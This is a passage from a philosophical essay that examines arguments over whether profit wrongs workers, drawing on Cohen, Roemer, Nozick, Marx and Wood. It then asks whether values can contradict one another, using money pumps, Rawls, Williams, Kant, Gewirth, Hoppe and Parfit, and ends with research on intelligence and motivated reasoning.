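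Some Marxists think Cohen conceded too much. In *Marx and Cohen on Exploitation and the Labor Theory of Value*, Holmstrom argues that Marx's charge does require the labour theory, and that Cohen's idea of exploitation is theoretically and morally weaker than Marx's. Marxist-Humanist Initiative's *Marx Systematically Exploited by Burgis* complains that writers in this tradition separate the idea of exploitation from Marx's theory, redefine it as unjust income distribution and still attach his name to it. That complaint may be right about Marx, but someone who wants to know whether profit is unjust can use a good argument even if Marx would have disliked it.

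In his reply to Holmstrom, Cohen made a much larger concession, that the Plain Argument lacked a premise about who owned what before the worker and the owner made their bargain. Workers accept wages that leave the owner a profit because he has a mill and they don't. If he is morally entitled to the mill, he may charge for its use, even if labour created all the value. Otherwise he is charging them for something that should never have been his, and the profit is unjust whatever explains its size. Cohen called the moral status of private capital a very important and very difficult question, and did not try to answer it there.

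This seems to me a better argument than the one about value, but it is a separate argument. A Marxist who adopts it has to defend a claim about property, and cannot do so by citing facts about hours of labour.

### Exploited iron

The other main attack came from the American economist John Roemer. According to Schweickart's *A Democratic Theory of Economic Exploitation Dialectically Developed*, Roemer's *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982) decisively changed the debate. Many Marxists took Morishima's theorem, which ties profit to surplus value, to show that profit comes from labour. Under Roemer's generalised commodity exploitation theorem, the same tie holds for any other commodity used, directly or indirectly, to make everything else.

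The iron and corn economy described earlier shows how this works. An hour of labour costs the employer half a unit of corn, which contains half an hour of labour. So it takes only half an hour of labour to sustain an hour of it, and the other half-hour is surplus. Now measure everything in iron instead, and treat the corn that workers eat as one more input:

1. A unit of corn takes 1/6 of a unit of iron and 5/6 of an hour of work. For that work the workers eat 5/12 of a unit of corn, which itself took iron to grow.
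2. If *c* is all the iron behind a unit of corn, then *c* = 1/6 + (5/12)*c*, so *c* = 2/7.
3. A unit of iron takes 1/2 a unit of iron and 1/2 an hour of work, for which the workers eat 1/4 of a unit of corn. That corn contains 1/4 × 2/7 = 1/14 of a unit of iron.
4. So it takes 1/2 + 1/14 = 4/7 of a unit of iron to produce a whole unit.

Iron therefore yields more iron than it costs, just as labour yields more labour than it costs. The same is true of corn:

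| | Needed to provide one unit | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Iron | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Corn | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Iron is exploited by the same measure as the workers. If the wage rises to one unit of corn an hour, the owners' profit disappears, and so does the surplus in every row. Producing a unit of iron, for example, then takes exactly one unit of iron. The three surpluses appear and disappear together because each exists only when the economy produces more than it uses up, counting what the workers eat as used up.

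The workers do perform surplus labour, since they work eighteen hours for goods that contain nine hours of labour, and Roemer did not show otherwise. But a Marxist can't infer from this that labour is the special source of profit, because the same reasoning would prove the same of iron.

The obvious reply is that workers can be wronged and iron can't. Workers get tired, have other things to do with their lives, and may be right to resent what happens to them. This is a good reason to care about the labour row in the table and ignore the others, but it is a moral reason and can't be derived from the table.

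The capacity to be wronged also does not by itself give anyone a right to what their work produces. A carter can wrong his horse by whipping it, but people who oppose whipping horses don't usually say that the horse should get the profits of the haulage business. To complete the reply, the Marxist must add that people, unlike horses, have a claim to what they make or to a fair share of the means of making it.

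Roemer defines workers under capitalism as exploited if withdrawing with an equal share of society's productive property would leave them better off and the owners worse off. This definition excludes commodities such as iron, which cannot be better or worse off. But calling exploitation in this sense unjust assumes that equal shares are the fair starting point, and an owner who bought his mill with his savings would deny that. *A Progress Report on Marxian Economic Theory* (Yoshihara 2016) surveys Roemer's definition and later proposals, including those of Erik Olin Wright and Nicholas Vrousalis.

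### Whether makers should own what they make

The first course is more popular, and is probably what people mean when they say that workers deserve the full product of their labour. The principle is that makers should own what they make. Elson regarded such arguments as closer to older socialist doctrines of natural right than to Marx. The principle isn't about prices, so price data can't refute it, but we can ask whether people who hold it would accept what it implies.

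The spinner makes her yarn from cotton that someone else bought, much as a mechanic repairs a car that belongs to a customer. The mechanic does not come to own the car, however much his work adds to its value. He is owed the agreed fee. A defender of the exploitation claim could say that the customer has a right to the car but the mill owner has no right to the cotton. That may be true, but the argument then returns to Cohen's question about property.

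The American philosopher Robert Nozick raised a related objection to Locke's theory of property in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why someone who mixes what he owns with what he doesn't own should gain the second rather than lose the first. Someone who pours his can of tomato juice into the sea does not come to own the sea. The example is a little unfair to Locke, since pouring away juice improves nothing, whereas spinning improves cotton. But if ownership comes from improvement, the spinner has a claim to the improvement and not obviously to all of the yarn.

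Tools raise a worse problem. Suppose a woman builds a spinning wheel and leaves it to her grandson, who can't spin. A neighbour offers him a tenth of her yarn to use the wheel. He made neither the wheel nor the yarn. But if his grandmother owned the wheel because she had made it, she could presumably give it to anyone she liked, and if it is now his, he can presumably refuse to lend it for nothing. So the principle that people own what they make, which was supposed to condemn income from ownership, allows it in this case.

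Someone who holds the principle could forbid people to leave tools to their families or to charge for lending them, but either rule restricts what makers may do with things they have made. He could also accept the grandson's tenth and object only to property with a worse history. According to *The Controversy About Marx and Justice* (Geras, 1989), Marx emphasised the theft of common land and the violence with which capitalism began, although a capitalism with cleaner origins is conceivable. Even Nozick agreed that people have no right to what they or their predecessors took by force. So a socialist and Nozick could both condemn a mill with a bad enough history without settling whether profit is always unjust.

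Another difficulty is that Nozick could use the same principle to argue against taxation. If people own what they produce, a surgeon owns what she earns, and the state takes what is hers when it taxes her to support people who earn nothing. Nozick thought taxing earnings from labour was on a par with forced labour. Few people who say workers deserve the whole product want to agree with him about taxes.

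Nozick also denied that workers still had to work for capitalists. He said they had savings and their unions had large pension funds, so they could set up their own factories if they were willing to bear the risk. Nozick overlooks workers without savings, who couldn't support themselves until a new factory made sales. His argument also doesn't refute Cohen's later position that exploitation depends on whether the bargaining position was fair, and that force is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

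Evidence can bear on one part of the dispute, since a person who condemns profit because owners do nothing for it may be wrong about what owners do. Noahpinion's *Is the Labor Theory of Value useful at all?* treats the theory as a moral view about where income should go, and cites work by the economists Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick. They used American tax records for 11 million firms and their owners, and found that the profits of certain privately held businesses fall by three-quarters after the owner retires or dies early. If so, much of what looks like income from owning a business is pay for running it.

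Cohen had already allowed that owners who manage their firms are also working, and he applied the charge of exploitation only to what they receive for owning. The tax records therefore suggest that the charge covers much less of these owners' income than it first appears to. The records have little bearing on someone who inherits shares in a large company and never works there. Anyone who would drop the charge against working owners holds it as a non-basic judgement in Sen's sense, so the evidence can change it.

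### The Gotha Programme

Marx rejected the principle that workers should receive everything they produce. The draft programme for the 1875 Gotha congress, where two German socialist parties merged, demanded the "undiminished" proceeds of labour for all members of society. In *Critique of the Gotha Programme*, Marx argued that if this included people who do not work, the workers would not receive undiminished proceeds, and if it excluded them, not all members of society would have an equal right to the proceeds.

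He then listed what even a society without owners would have to set aside before paying anyone. It would have to replace worn-out equipment, expand production, and insure against accidents and natural disasters. From what was left, it would pay for administration, schools and health services, and support people unable to work.

Suppose the workers in the iron and corn economy take over both industries. They still make 18 units of corn a year beyond the materials they use up. They store 4 units against a bad harvest, and spend 2 on schools and 3 on people who are too ill to work. That leaves 9 units for the workers, the same amount the owners used to pay them. They still work 18 hours and take home goods containing 9 hours of labour. Marx's technical measure, applied to what they take home, gives the same result as before, though nobody is making a profit.

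Nozick made this objection in general terms, pointing out that such exploitation would exist in any society that invested for the future or supported people who could not work. Schweickart calls Nozick's critique rather crude, and quotes his conclusion that Marxian exploitation "is the exploitation of people's lack of understanding of economics". But Nozick was right on this point. If exploitation only means working longer than it takes to make the goods you take home, it isn't always wrong.

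Marx's answer was that a worker who loses something as a private individual gets it back, directly or indirectly, as a member of society. That works well for the store of corn and the school, but less well for someone who has been too ill to work since birth and whom the others will support for life. They may be glad to support him, and most people think they should. But people who think so believe that his need gives him a claim on things he did not make, and that belief limits the principle that makers should own what they make.

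Marx also criticised payment by labour, even after the deductions. In the first phase of communism, he wrote, each worker would get a certificate for the hours worked and exchange it for goods that took the same number of hours to make. A strong man would earn more than a weak one because he could work longer or harder. Two people who did the same work would get the same amount, even if one had four children to feed. Marx called these defects unavoidable at first, but looked forward to a society that would take from each person according to ability and give to each according to need.

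A socialist can adopt this second standard, distribution according to need, and still object to profit. In a footnote to his 1979 paper, Cohen said that such a person could still think the owner exploits the worker, because the owner isn't paid according to need. People who can't work are then no longer a counterexample, since they have the best claim of anyone. But the worker can no longer say "I made it, so it's mine", and a healthy spinner with no family might be entitled to less than she gets now.

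### Whether Marx thought profit unjust

If Marx didn't believe that makers should own what they make, he may not have thought profit unjust. The American philosopher Allen Wood argued in "The Marxian Critique of Justice" (1972) that he did not. In Wood's reading, Marx held that each way of organising production has its own standards of justice. By capitalism's standards, profit is just, because the owner pays the full value of labour power and may use what he has bought. Marx remarked that the owner's good luck is no "injury" to the seller, and Wood translates the German word, *Unrecht*, as "injustice". Wood accepted that Marx condemned capitalism, but thought he did so because it made people miserable and unfree.

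A good deal of evidence supports this. Marx dismissed talk of fair distribution as "obsolete verbal rubbish". When he had to put some phrases about right, duty and justice into the rules of the International, the workers' association he helped to lead, he told Engels that he had placed them where they could do no harm.

On the other side, Marx repeatedly called profit robbery, and its proceeds loot and booty. Cohen argued that Marx thought owners stole, but not by capitalist standards, so Marx must have had some other standard in mind. Wood's defenders reply that people jokingly say "I was robbed" after paying too much for a jacket. A single remark by Marx could be such a joke, but he used this language for decades. He also called payment according to labour an advance on capitalism, and payment according to need a further advance, which is odd if he had no standard for comparing them.

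Geras concludes that Marx thought capitalism was unjust without realising that he thought so. Marx associated "justice" with existing law and the division of incomes, so he denied that capitalism was unjust when he considered the question directly, although much of what he wrote implied that it was. McCarney, in *Marx and Justice Again*, doubts that Marx was this confused. Geras reaffirmed the claim in *Bringing Marx to Justice*, seven years after first making it. His reading seems the best available, because it accounts for both Marx's direct denials and the writing that contradicts them. On this reading, Marx resembled many of his followers, who say that exploitation is a purely scientific term but express moral disapproval when they use it.

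Marx's opinion doesn't settle whether profit is unjust, but the view Wood attributes to him would if it were true. If our only standards of justice are those of capitalism, and profit meets them, then it can't be true that profit is unjust. *Did Marx really think that capitalism is unjust?* defends part of this view by comparing capitalism to a game. We can't complain that football prevents players from scoring real goals, because the rules of football define what a goal is.

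The comparison is helpful, but it leaves room to criticise the rules. Players sometimes complain that a penalty shoot-out favours the team that kicks first, and they can do so without doubting who won. Similarly, a spinner can agree that the mill owner has a legal right to his profit and still think the law is unfair.

The same article raises a more serious problem for Wood's version, which holds that a practice is just if it suits the prevailing economy. The historian Seymour Drescher argued that Britain's slave economy was still thriving when Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807. If he was right, the trade suited British capitalism, and Wood's account implies that the abolitionists ended a just practice. Anyone who can't believe that has a reason to reject Wood's account, and so to reject this way of refuting the moral claim.

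### What fell and what became costly

Arguments refuted some of the beliefs in this dispute, and those refutations hold whatever one thinks of mill owners. Nobody can consistently hold that value depends on the labour now required and also that it depends on the labour already spent. It is also inconsistent to accept the figures for iron and corn and say that labour is the only input that yields a surplus. The argument from "labour alone creates value" to "profit wrongs the worker" is invalid without a moral premise.

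The principle that makers should own everything they make was not refuted in that way. Someone could hold it without contradiction if they accepted that people who can't work would depend on charity and that the grandson could charge for the spinning wheel. Most people who hold the principle would find those consequences unacceptable. They can keep part of it by saying that nobody should profit from property they have no right to, which even Nozick accepted. But then they have to say which owners have no right to their mills, and why.

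## Whether values themselves can contradict one another

Suppose a man has no false beliefs about mills, machines or wages. He thinks makers should own everything they make, and he accepts what this implies for people too ill to work. To refute him by finding a contradiction, a critic would have to find it among his values.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Rose can work at a cooperative for $500 a week, at a council-owned mill for $550 or at a private mill for $600. She likes workers to have a say in how their workplace is run, and they have the most say at the cooperative and the least at the private mill. For her, an extra $50 a week doesn't make up for having less say, but an extra $100 does. So she prefers the cooperative to the council mill, the council mill to the private mill, and the private mill to the cooperative.

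Rose has the job at the cooperative, and an agency charges a dollar for each move:

1. She pays $1 to move from the cooperative to the private mill.
2. She pays $1 to move from the private mill to the council mill.
3. She pays $1 to move from the council mill back to the cooperative.

She now has the job she started with and $3 less, and the agency can repeat the trades. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump. Each trade got her a job she preferred, even after the fee, so the fault seems to lie in her preferences.

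A common reply is that this works only if Rose doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that the agency has three offers and will close as soon as she refuses one. At the third offer she would pay to go back to the cooperative, so accepting the second would leave her there, $3 poorer. She would rather stay at the private mill, $1 poorer, so she accepts the first offer and refuses the second. She has paid a dollar for a job she prefers to her old one, and nobody has exploited her.

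The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this reply to the standard pump but rearranges the offers so that looking ahead doesn't help. Rose again starts at the cooperative, and this time the agency explains everything in advance:

1. She can pay $1 to keep her job, and the offers end.
2. If she refuses, she can move to the council mill for nothing, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses that too, she can move to the private mill for nothing.

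If she refused all three offers, she would keep her job at the cooperative without paying anything. But she knows she would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would leave her at the private mill. She prefers the council mill, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore leave her at the council mill, and she would rather pay a dollar to stay at the cooperative. So she accepts the first offer and pays for a job she could have kept for free. With a longer series of offers, the agency could take more than a million dollars from her.

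Philosophers already knew of money pumps that work on people who look ahead. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) objected that the usual reasoning about these pumps implausibly assumes that a person would still choose rationally after choosing irrationally. In their new version, Rose's reasoning leads her to stop at the first offer, so the argument needs a much weaker assumption.

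Rose might resolve to refuse every offer. Gustafsson rejects this reply because he holds that what she should choose at any point depends only on the options still open to her, and by the third offer she would rather move. This may be less obvious than he thinks, since people do sometimes keep resolutions, such as diets, when they would rather break them. Rose might also say that paying a dollar to keep her job is a worse outcome if she could have kept it for nothing. Gustafsson answers that if people could divide outcomes as finely as they liked, no series of choices would ever count as irrational. So he counts two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Some restriction of this kind seems necessary, but it means that nobody can show Rose is irrational from the pattern of her preferences without first judging which differences are worth caring about.

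The argument doesn't count against any single thing Rose wants. There are eight ways to answer the three questions about which of two jobs she prefers, and only two are circular. Each job comes first in two of the other six. A socialist who ranks the cooperative first is safe from the pump, and so is a mill owner who ranks the private mill first. Rose can escape by reversing any one of her three preferences. The British philosopher Derek Parfit also thought preferences like hers irrational, and wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a set of desires may be irrational even if no single desire in it is.

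Rose has not contradicted herself, because preferences are not statements. She would contradict herself if she said that each job was *better* than the one she likes less, and also accepted that if one job is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Most people accept this, though the American philosopher Larry Temkin has questioned it.

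### Rawls on revising principles

Moral principles can conflict even when a person's preferences aren't circular. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described a way to deal with such conflicts. A person starts from her considered judgements, those she makes calmly and confidently with nothing to gain, such as that slavery is unjust. She then looks for principles that account for them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she may revise either, going back and forth until they fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. He also wanted her to consider the main rival theories and the arguments for them, so that she would do more than make her initial opinions consistent.

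Ruth and Edith, sisters who both work as spinners, start out agreeing that people should own everything they make and that a neighbour who is too ill to work has a right to food. These convictions conflict because somebody else has to make the neighbour's bread. Marx raised the same conflict in his objection to the Gotha draft.

Ruth is surer about the neighbour than about the principle, so she decides that makers own what they make, less a share for those who can't provide for themselves. When a friend asks whether the share is also for a man who could work but prefers to fish, she says no. Edith is surer about the principle, so she decides that feeding the neighbour is a kindness he has no right to demand. When the friend asks what happens in a village where nobody is kind, Edith says the villagers would be wicked, but the bread would still be theirs. Both sisters now hold consistent positions,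 and they disagree with each other.

Rawls's method doesn't determine which sister is right. Each gave up whichever conviction she was less sure of, and they were sure of different things. Rawls assumed only that the principles people reached would be roughly the same or would fall into a few main types. His dispute with Robert Nozick, a colleague at Harvard, is a real example of such a disagreement. Rawls thought that nobody deserves the talents they were born with, and that inequalities of wealth are just only if they benefit the people who have least. Nozick thought that any distribution was just if people had acquired their property fairly and traded it freely. Each knew the other's arguments well. Nozick later called his earlier position seriously inadequate, but he didn't say that he had found a contradiction in it.

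Critics such as the American philosopher Richard Brandt objected that making a set of prejudices consistent doesn't make them true. The philosopher Norman Daniels replied that a person using the method must also consider theories about people and societies, which may show that one of her judgements rests on a mistake. That is a good answer when someone has made such a mistake, but Ruth and Edith agree about how bread gets made and how ill their neighbour is. One of them may still be wrong about justice, as Moore would have said, but a test of consistency wouldn't show which.

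### When two duties conflict

Ruth and Edith both assumed that they had to give up one of their two convictions. The philosopher Bernard Williams challenged that kind of assumption in his 1965 essay *Ethical consistency*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), he thought our ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory to capture.

Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, explains how a conflict of duties can seem to produce a contradiction. In one of his examples, Mary has promised to meet one friend at the airport at seven and another at the gym, some distance away, at the same time:

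1. Mary ought to be at the airport at seven.
2. Mary ought to be at the gym at seven.
3. She cannot be at both.
4. She ought to be at both. (This combines lines 1 and 2.)
5. It is not the case that she ought to be at both. (This follows from line 3 if people ought to do only what they can do.)

Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, and by explosion a contradiction entails anything, so it would follow that Mary ought to stay in bed. Philosophers call the rule behind line 4 agglomeration. Fives (2024) notes that people who deny that duties can really conflict need both this rule and the principle that "ought" implies "can". Williams rejected agglomeration. He said that someone in Mary's position thinks she ought to do each of the two things, not that she ought to do both, just as she can do each but not both.

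Beirlaen thinks Williams went too far, because we often need to combine duties. Suppose the law requires Smith to fight or do some other service for his country, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that he ought to do the other service, but proving this in the standard logic of obligation requires combining his two duties. Beirlaen therefore suggests combining duties only when a person can fulfil them together. If Mary's airport meeting were at ten, she ought to go to both. This restriction is sensible, and it still blocks the contradiction at seven o'clock.

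So Mary's difficulty doesn't refute the principle that people should keep their promises. The conflict arose because the airport was far from the gym, and on another evening she could have kept both promises. Williams made the same point about Agamemnon, who had to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet could sail for Troy. He could have done his duty both as a father and as a commander if a goddess hadn't been holding up the ships.

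Williams contrasted such cases with a man who thinks that he ought not to take part in any blood sport and also that he ought to go foxhunting. The man could not follow both principles in any conceivable world, so they really are inconsistent. But Williams doubted that cases like this raised any interesting questions of their own. They are probably rare, because most people would notice the inconsistency.

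Ruth's two convictions conflict as Mary's promises do, since a village where nobody was ill could honour both. She might therefore keep both and say that taking bread from a spinner to feed the neighbour is right but still wrongs the spinner. Williams thought that a duty can survive when a person rightly acts against it, and that her regret is a sign of this. By contrast, if Ruth believes that today is Monday and also market day, and then learns that the market is on Thursday, she drops one belief and doesn't miss it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* adds that he thought rationality requires us to regard conflicts between beliefs as removable, but does not require this of ethical conflicts.

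But regret is weak evidence that a duty survives. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own will feel terrible, but he has broken no duty. On the philosopher W. D. Ross's simpler account in *The Right and the Good* (1930), each promise gives Mary a reason that counts, and her final duty is whatever the stronger reason supports. On either account, the conflict doesn't show that her principles contradict each other. But Williams's account creates a problem for Ruth. If she has to wrong some spinner every week for as long as anyone is ill, her belief that makers should own everything they make has little effect on what happens to the bread.

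### Kant's false promise

Some philosophers have looked for values that nobody could act on consistently, whatever else they believed. The best-known example comes from Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A man needs money, and he thinks of borrowing it on a promise that he knows he won't keep. Kant asks what would happen if everyone did the same:

1. The man's rule is to get money when he needs it by falsely promising to repay it.
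2. If this rule were a universal law, everyone who needed money would make such promises.
3. Lenders would stop believing them.
4. So nobody could get money in this way.
5. So the man cannot both intend to get money by a false promise and want his rule to be a universal law.

Kantians call this a contradiction in conception, because the man cannot conceive of his rule as a universal law. They distinguish it from a contradiction in the will, such as the one Kant found in a rule of never helping others. Everyone could follow that rule, but Kant thought nobody could want everyone to follow it, since each of us may need help.

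The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel objected that a world without promises contains no contradiction. In 1985, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave what is probably the best reply. She argued that the contradiction is between the purposes of the man making the false promise, who means to get something by it and also wants a world in which false promises don't work.

That explains line 5, but only for someone who wants his rule to be a universal law. An ordinary swindler wants other people to keep their promises, so that lenders will go on trusting him. Kantians reply that a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same position. But the swindler can agree that other borrowers have just as good a reason to cheat, and hope that they never think of it. His plan is unfair but consistent. Saying that he may not make an exception of himself is already a moral judgement.

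Some innocent people also fail the test. A commuter who leaves home at six to avoid traffic fails it, because if everyone left at six there would be traffic then. A mill owner whose rule is to live by employing others fails because if everyone were an employer there would be nobody to employ, but a spinner whose rule is to live by working for an employer fails as well. Kantians would restate these rules more carefully, for example as "If I own a mill, I will hire anyone willing to work for the wage I offer," which everyone could follow. So the verdict on profit depends on how we state the owner's rule, and people who disagree about profit are likely to state it differently.

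### Gewirth on what every agent must claim

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth started from something that even a swindler does, which is to act for a purpose. Gewirth's argument goes roughly like this, and each person is meant to work through it for himself:

1. I act to get something that I think worth getting.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need some freedom and well-being to pursue them.
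3. So I must have freedom and well-being.
4. So I must hold that I have a right to them, and that other people ought not to take them away.
5. I claim this right simply because I am someone who acts for purposes.
6. So I must accept that everyone else who acts for purposes has the same right.

If the argument works, a person who denies that others have these rights contradicts something he is committed to whenever he does anything.

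Most critics attack line 4. If two shipwrecked sailors find a plank that will hold only one of them, each must have it to live, but neither has to think that the other ought to let go. Gewirth replied that a person who denies having the right must accept that other people may take away his freedom and well-being, and that this would conflict with line 3, in which the person said that he must have them.

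In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (2006, first published 1985), Williams disputes the step from needing something to laying down a rule about it. The sailor can just hang on without saying whether the other man may take the plank. This seems a good answer, because only people who already make judgements about what others may do have to accept line 4. Almost everybody does make such judgements, and Gewirth's argument has some force against them. Someone who claims a right to his freedom solely on the grounds that he needs it to act will find it hard to explain why the spinner doesn't have the same right.

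Even then, the argument wouldn't settle the dispute about profit. Gewirth argued in *The Community of Rights* (1996) that his principle supports rights to employment and to democracy at work. Nozick also cared about people's freedom to pursue their own purposes but drew very different conclusions about property from it.

### Hoppe on arguing

Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a German-American economist in the tradition of Mises, thinks that people refute socialism by arguing for it. He took the method from the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about performative contradictions. These are statements that conflict with something the speaker has to take for granted in order to make them, as when someone says aloud "I am not speaking". Hoppe's argument, which he developed in the 1980s, runs roughly as follows:

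1. Anyone who wants to justify a rule has to argue for it.
2. People who argue try to persuade each other without force, so they accept that each of them controls his own body.
3. So they accept that each person owns his own body.
4. People also need material things to stay alive and argue, and the only fair way to acquire them is to be the first to use them or to get them by agreement from someone who owns them.
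5. So anyone who argues against private property contradicts himself.

Line 4 would need a good deal of defence, but line 3 is already doubtful. The economists Robert Murphy and Gene Callahan, who favour free markets, objected in 2006 that a person can use something in a debate without owning it. A prisoner can argue with his jailer about whether his sentence is fair. A guest can defend capitalism while sitting in his host's armchair. A person who believes that God owns everybody can say so without contradicting himself.

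Hoppe can reply that his claim is about what people can justify, not how they happen to argue. If a rule would let one side silence the other by force, nobody could justify it to the people it silenced. This is a better argument, but it supports a rule against silencing people and doesn't establish who owns a mill. A socialist can leave every mill owner free to speak while arguing that the mill belongs to the public. Habermas, who supervised Hoppe's doctorate, also reasoned from what people take for granted when they argue, but he defended a democracy in which citizens decide through discussion how to regulate property.

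A performative contradiction also doesn't show that a statement is false in general. "Nobody in this room is speaking" is false whenever somebody says it aloud in the room, but it is true when everyone there is silent. Even if nobody could argue against self-ownership without contradicting himself, people might still not own themselves.

### Indifference to Tuesdays

Somebody's values may be consistent and still look mad. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Hume would have found no false belief to correct. Parfit still called the preference irrational, meaning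 open to rational criticism, because he thought the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains.

Parfit objected to caring less about something because of an arbitrary line. Another of his characters gives generously to flood victims who live within a mile of his home, but won't help people who live a mile and a quarter away. Parfit didn't object to odd desires as such. He thought that wanting there to be parsley on the moon was "an excellent whim", and he saw nothing irrational in hating the squeak of chalk.

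Parfit's man is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays but minds it once Tuesday arrives, so a surgeon could make money from him. On Monday he would pay a dollar to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay another to move it back. But this shows only that his preferences change overnight, whereas Gustafsson's money pumps work on people whose preferences stay the same. The man would be consistent only if he were indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday.

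The American philosopher Sharon Street defended such a man in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She holds that what people have reason to do depends on their own values and what follows from them, so someone with eccentric but fully coherent values need not be making a mistake. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports that she thinks the man looks less irrational once we imagine him in detail. She calls him Indy, and in her version something in his make-up makes him feel detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals. He hardly suffers then, so Tuesday is a sensible day for his operation.

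The post answers that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Suppose he were offered a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and a machine that would give him the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it was Wednesday. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he only ever wanted to avoid suffering, like anyone else, but if he chooses the machine, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

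The post seems right that Indy is a different case. But it relies on the intuition that choosing Tuesday is irrational, and Street could ask what mistake the man has made, since he hasn't contradicted himself. Parfit would say that the awfulness of the pain gives the man a reason to avoid it, whether or not he cares. Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, rejects the arguments that Parfit later gave against views like Street's. Most people probably agree with Parfit about the operation, and if he is right, reasoning could criticise a consistent value as irrational, though not by deriving a contradiction from it.

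Parfit also warned against the short cut of saying that nobody who was thinking clearly would have such a preference. If we define "thinking clearly" to exclude irrational preferences, the claim is trivial, because we have to decide which preferences are irrational before we can say who is thinking clearly. Otherwise it is a prediction about people, which could be false. The same is true of the claim that nobody who thinks clearly could condemn profit.

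The Marxist's condemnation of profit rests on a distinction between working and owning, so a critic could not fairly call it arbitrary. That charge would be fair against someone who condemned only the profits that mills made on Tuesdays. The Marxist and his critic may give the wrong weight to work or to waiting, but neither relies on anything so arbitrary.

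## Whether greater intelligence removes such beliefs

Someone who says that nobody who thinks clearly could believe the labour theory, or condemn profit, may be predicting what would happen to people's opinions if they became more intelligent. That prediction could mean any of these:

- Intelligence removes false beliefs, such as the belief that goods always sell in proportion to the labour in them.
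- Intelligence removes inconsistent values, such as Rose's circular preferences about jobs.
- Intelligence leads to particular final values, meaning the things someone wants for their own sake. If so, a clever enough Marxist would stop minding profit.

A person could be right about every price, have no circular preferences, and still want a world without employers. Psychologists have studied how intelligence affects people's beliefs, but most of the arguments about final values come from philosophers thinking about artificial minds.

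### Why the belief is so common

In *Folk-economic beliefs*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer and the political scientist Michael Bang Petersen (2017) tried to explain why people with no training in economics hold similar opinions about it. One common belief they discuss is that labour is the source of value. People seldom state it so generally, but it shows up in opinions about pay, for example that low wages for hard physical work are unfair. Boyer (2021) reprints the article in *How People Think about the Economy* and complains that economists usually only point out that such beliefs are mistaken.

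Ignorance alone doesn't explain the belief. People who know nothing about economics tend to make the same few mistakes, whereas ignorance of quantum mechanics leaves people with vague opinions about it or none. Boyer and Petersen think this is because human minds evolved to handle exchange in small groups of foragers. When a forager carved a spear from a branch that nobody owned, his work made the spear his and accounted for nearly all its usefulness. Investors and consumer demand played almost no part. So people's intuitions about ownership depend on who had a thing first and how much work went into it, and not on the demand for it.

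On this account, people can learn to think differently about prices, just as they can learn physics that conflicts with their intuitions, but this takes effort and usually schooling. An intelligent person who never studied the subject might keep the belief for life.

Boyer and Petersen also don't expect such beliefs to be consistent. A man may think it is true "in some sense" that markets are bad, and also be glad that having several butchers in his town keeps prices low. He can hold both opinions for years without working out what either implies. Even a good reasoner may never look for the conflict, though he would find it if he did.

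The evidence for Boyer and Petersen's explanation is thin. The experiments they cite show that adults and even young children think working on an object gives a person some claim to own it. They think, for instance, that a statue belongs to the sculptor rather than the owner of the quarry. This is much closer to the moral claim than to the price claim. Boyer and Petersen say that researchers still need to test how people weigh labour against capital and demand. They also predict that people see owners as exploiters partly because workers seem to put in more effort, not only because workers are poorer, but this also needs testing. Critics have objected that different combinations of evolved intuitions could explain each belief equally well. Bendixen (2019), in *Sense or non sense*, contrasts the explanation with dual inheritance theory, which holds that culture evolves alongside genes. Someone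 who grew up in a family of trade unionists, for example, may simply have learned the belief at home.

### Ability and political bias

In 2013 the American legal scholar Dan Kahan and three colleagues reported that cleverness can make political bias worse. They showed 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results. For some people the table was about a skin cream, and for others it was about banning handguns. *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data* illustrates the task with these figures:

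| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with gun control and in 84 per cent of the others, so the table supports the view that gun control reduces crime. A common mistake is to compare only the numbers of cities where crime rose, 223 with gun control and 107 without, and conclude that gun control increases crime. Kahan's team swapped the headings for half of the people, so that for them the correct answer was that gun control increases crime.

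People who were good with numbers did much better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited them, compared with 25 points for less numerate partisans. Kahan called this motivated numeracy. If he was right, a more intelligent Marxist might be harder to persuade than a less intelligent one, because he would be better at finding flaws in studies that went against him and would accept the others without the same scrutiny.

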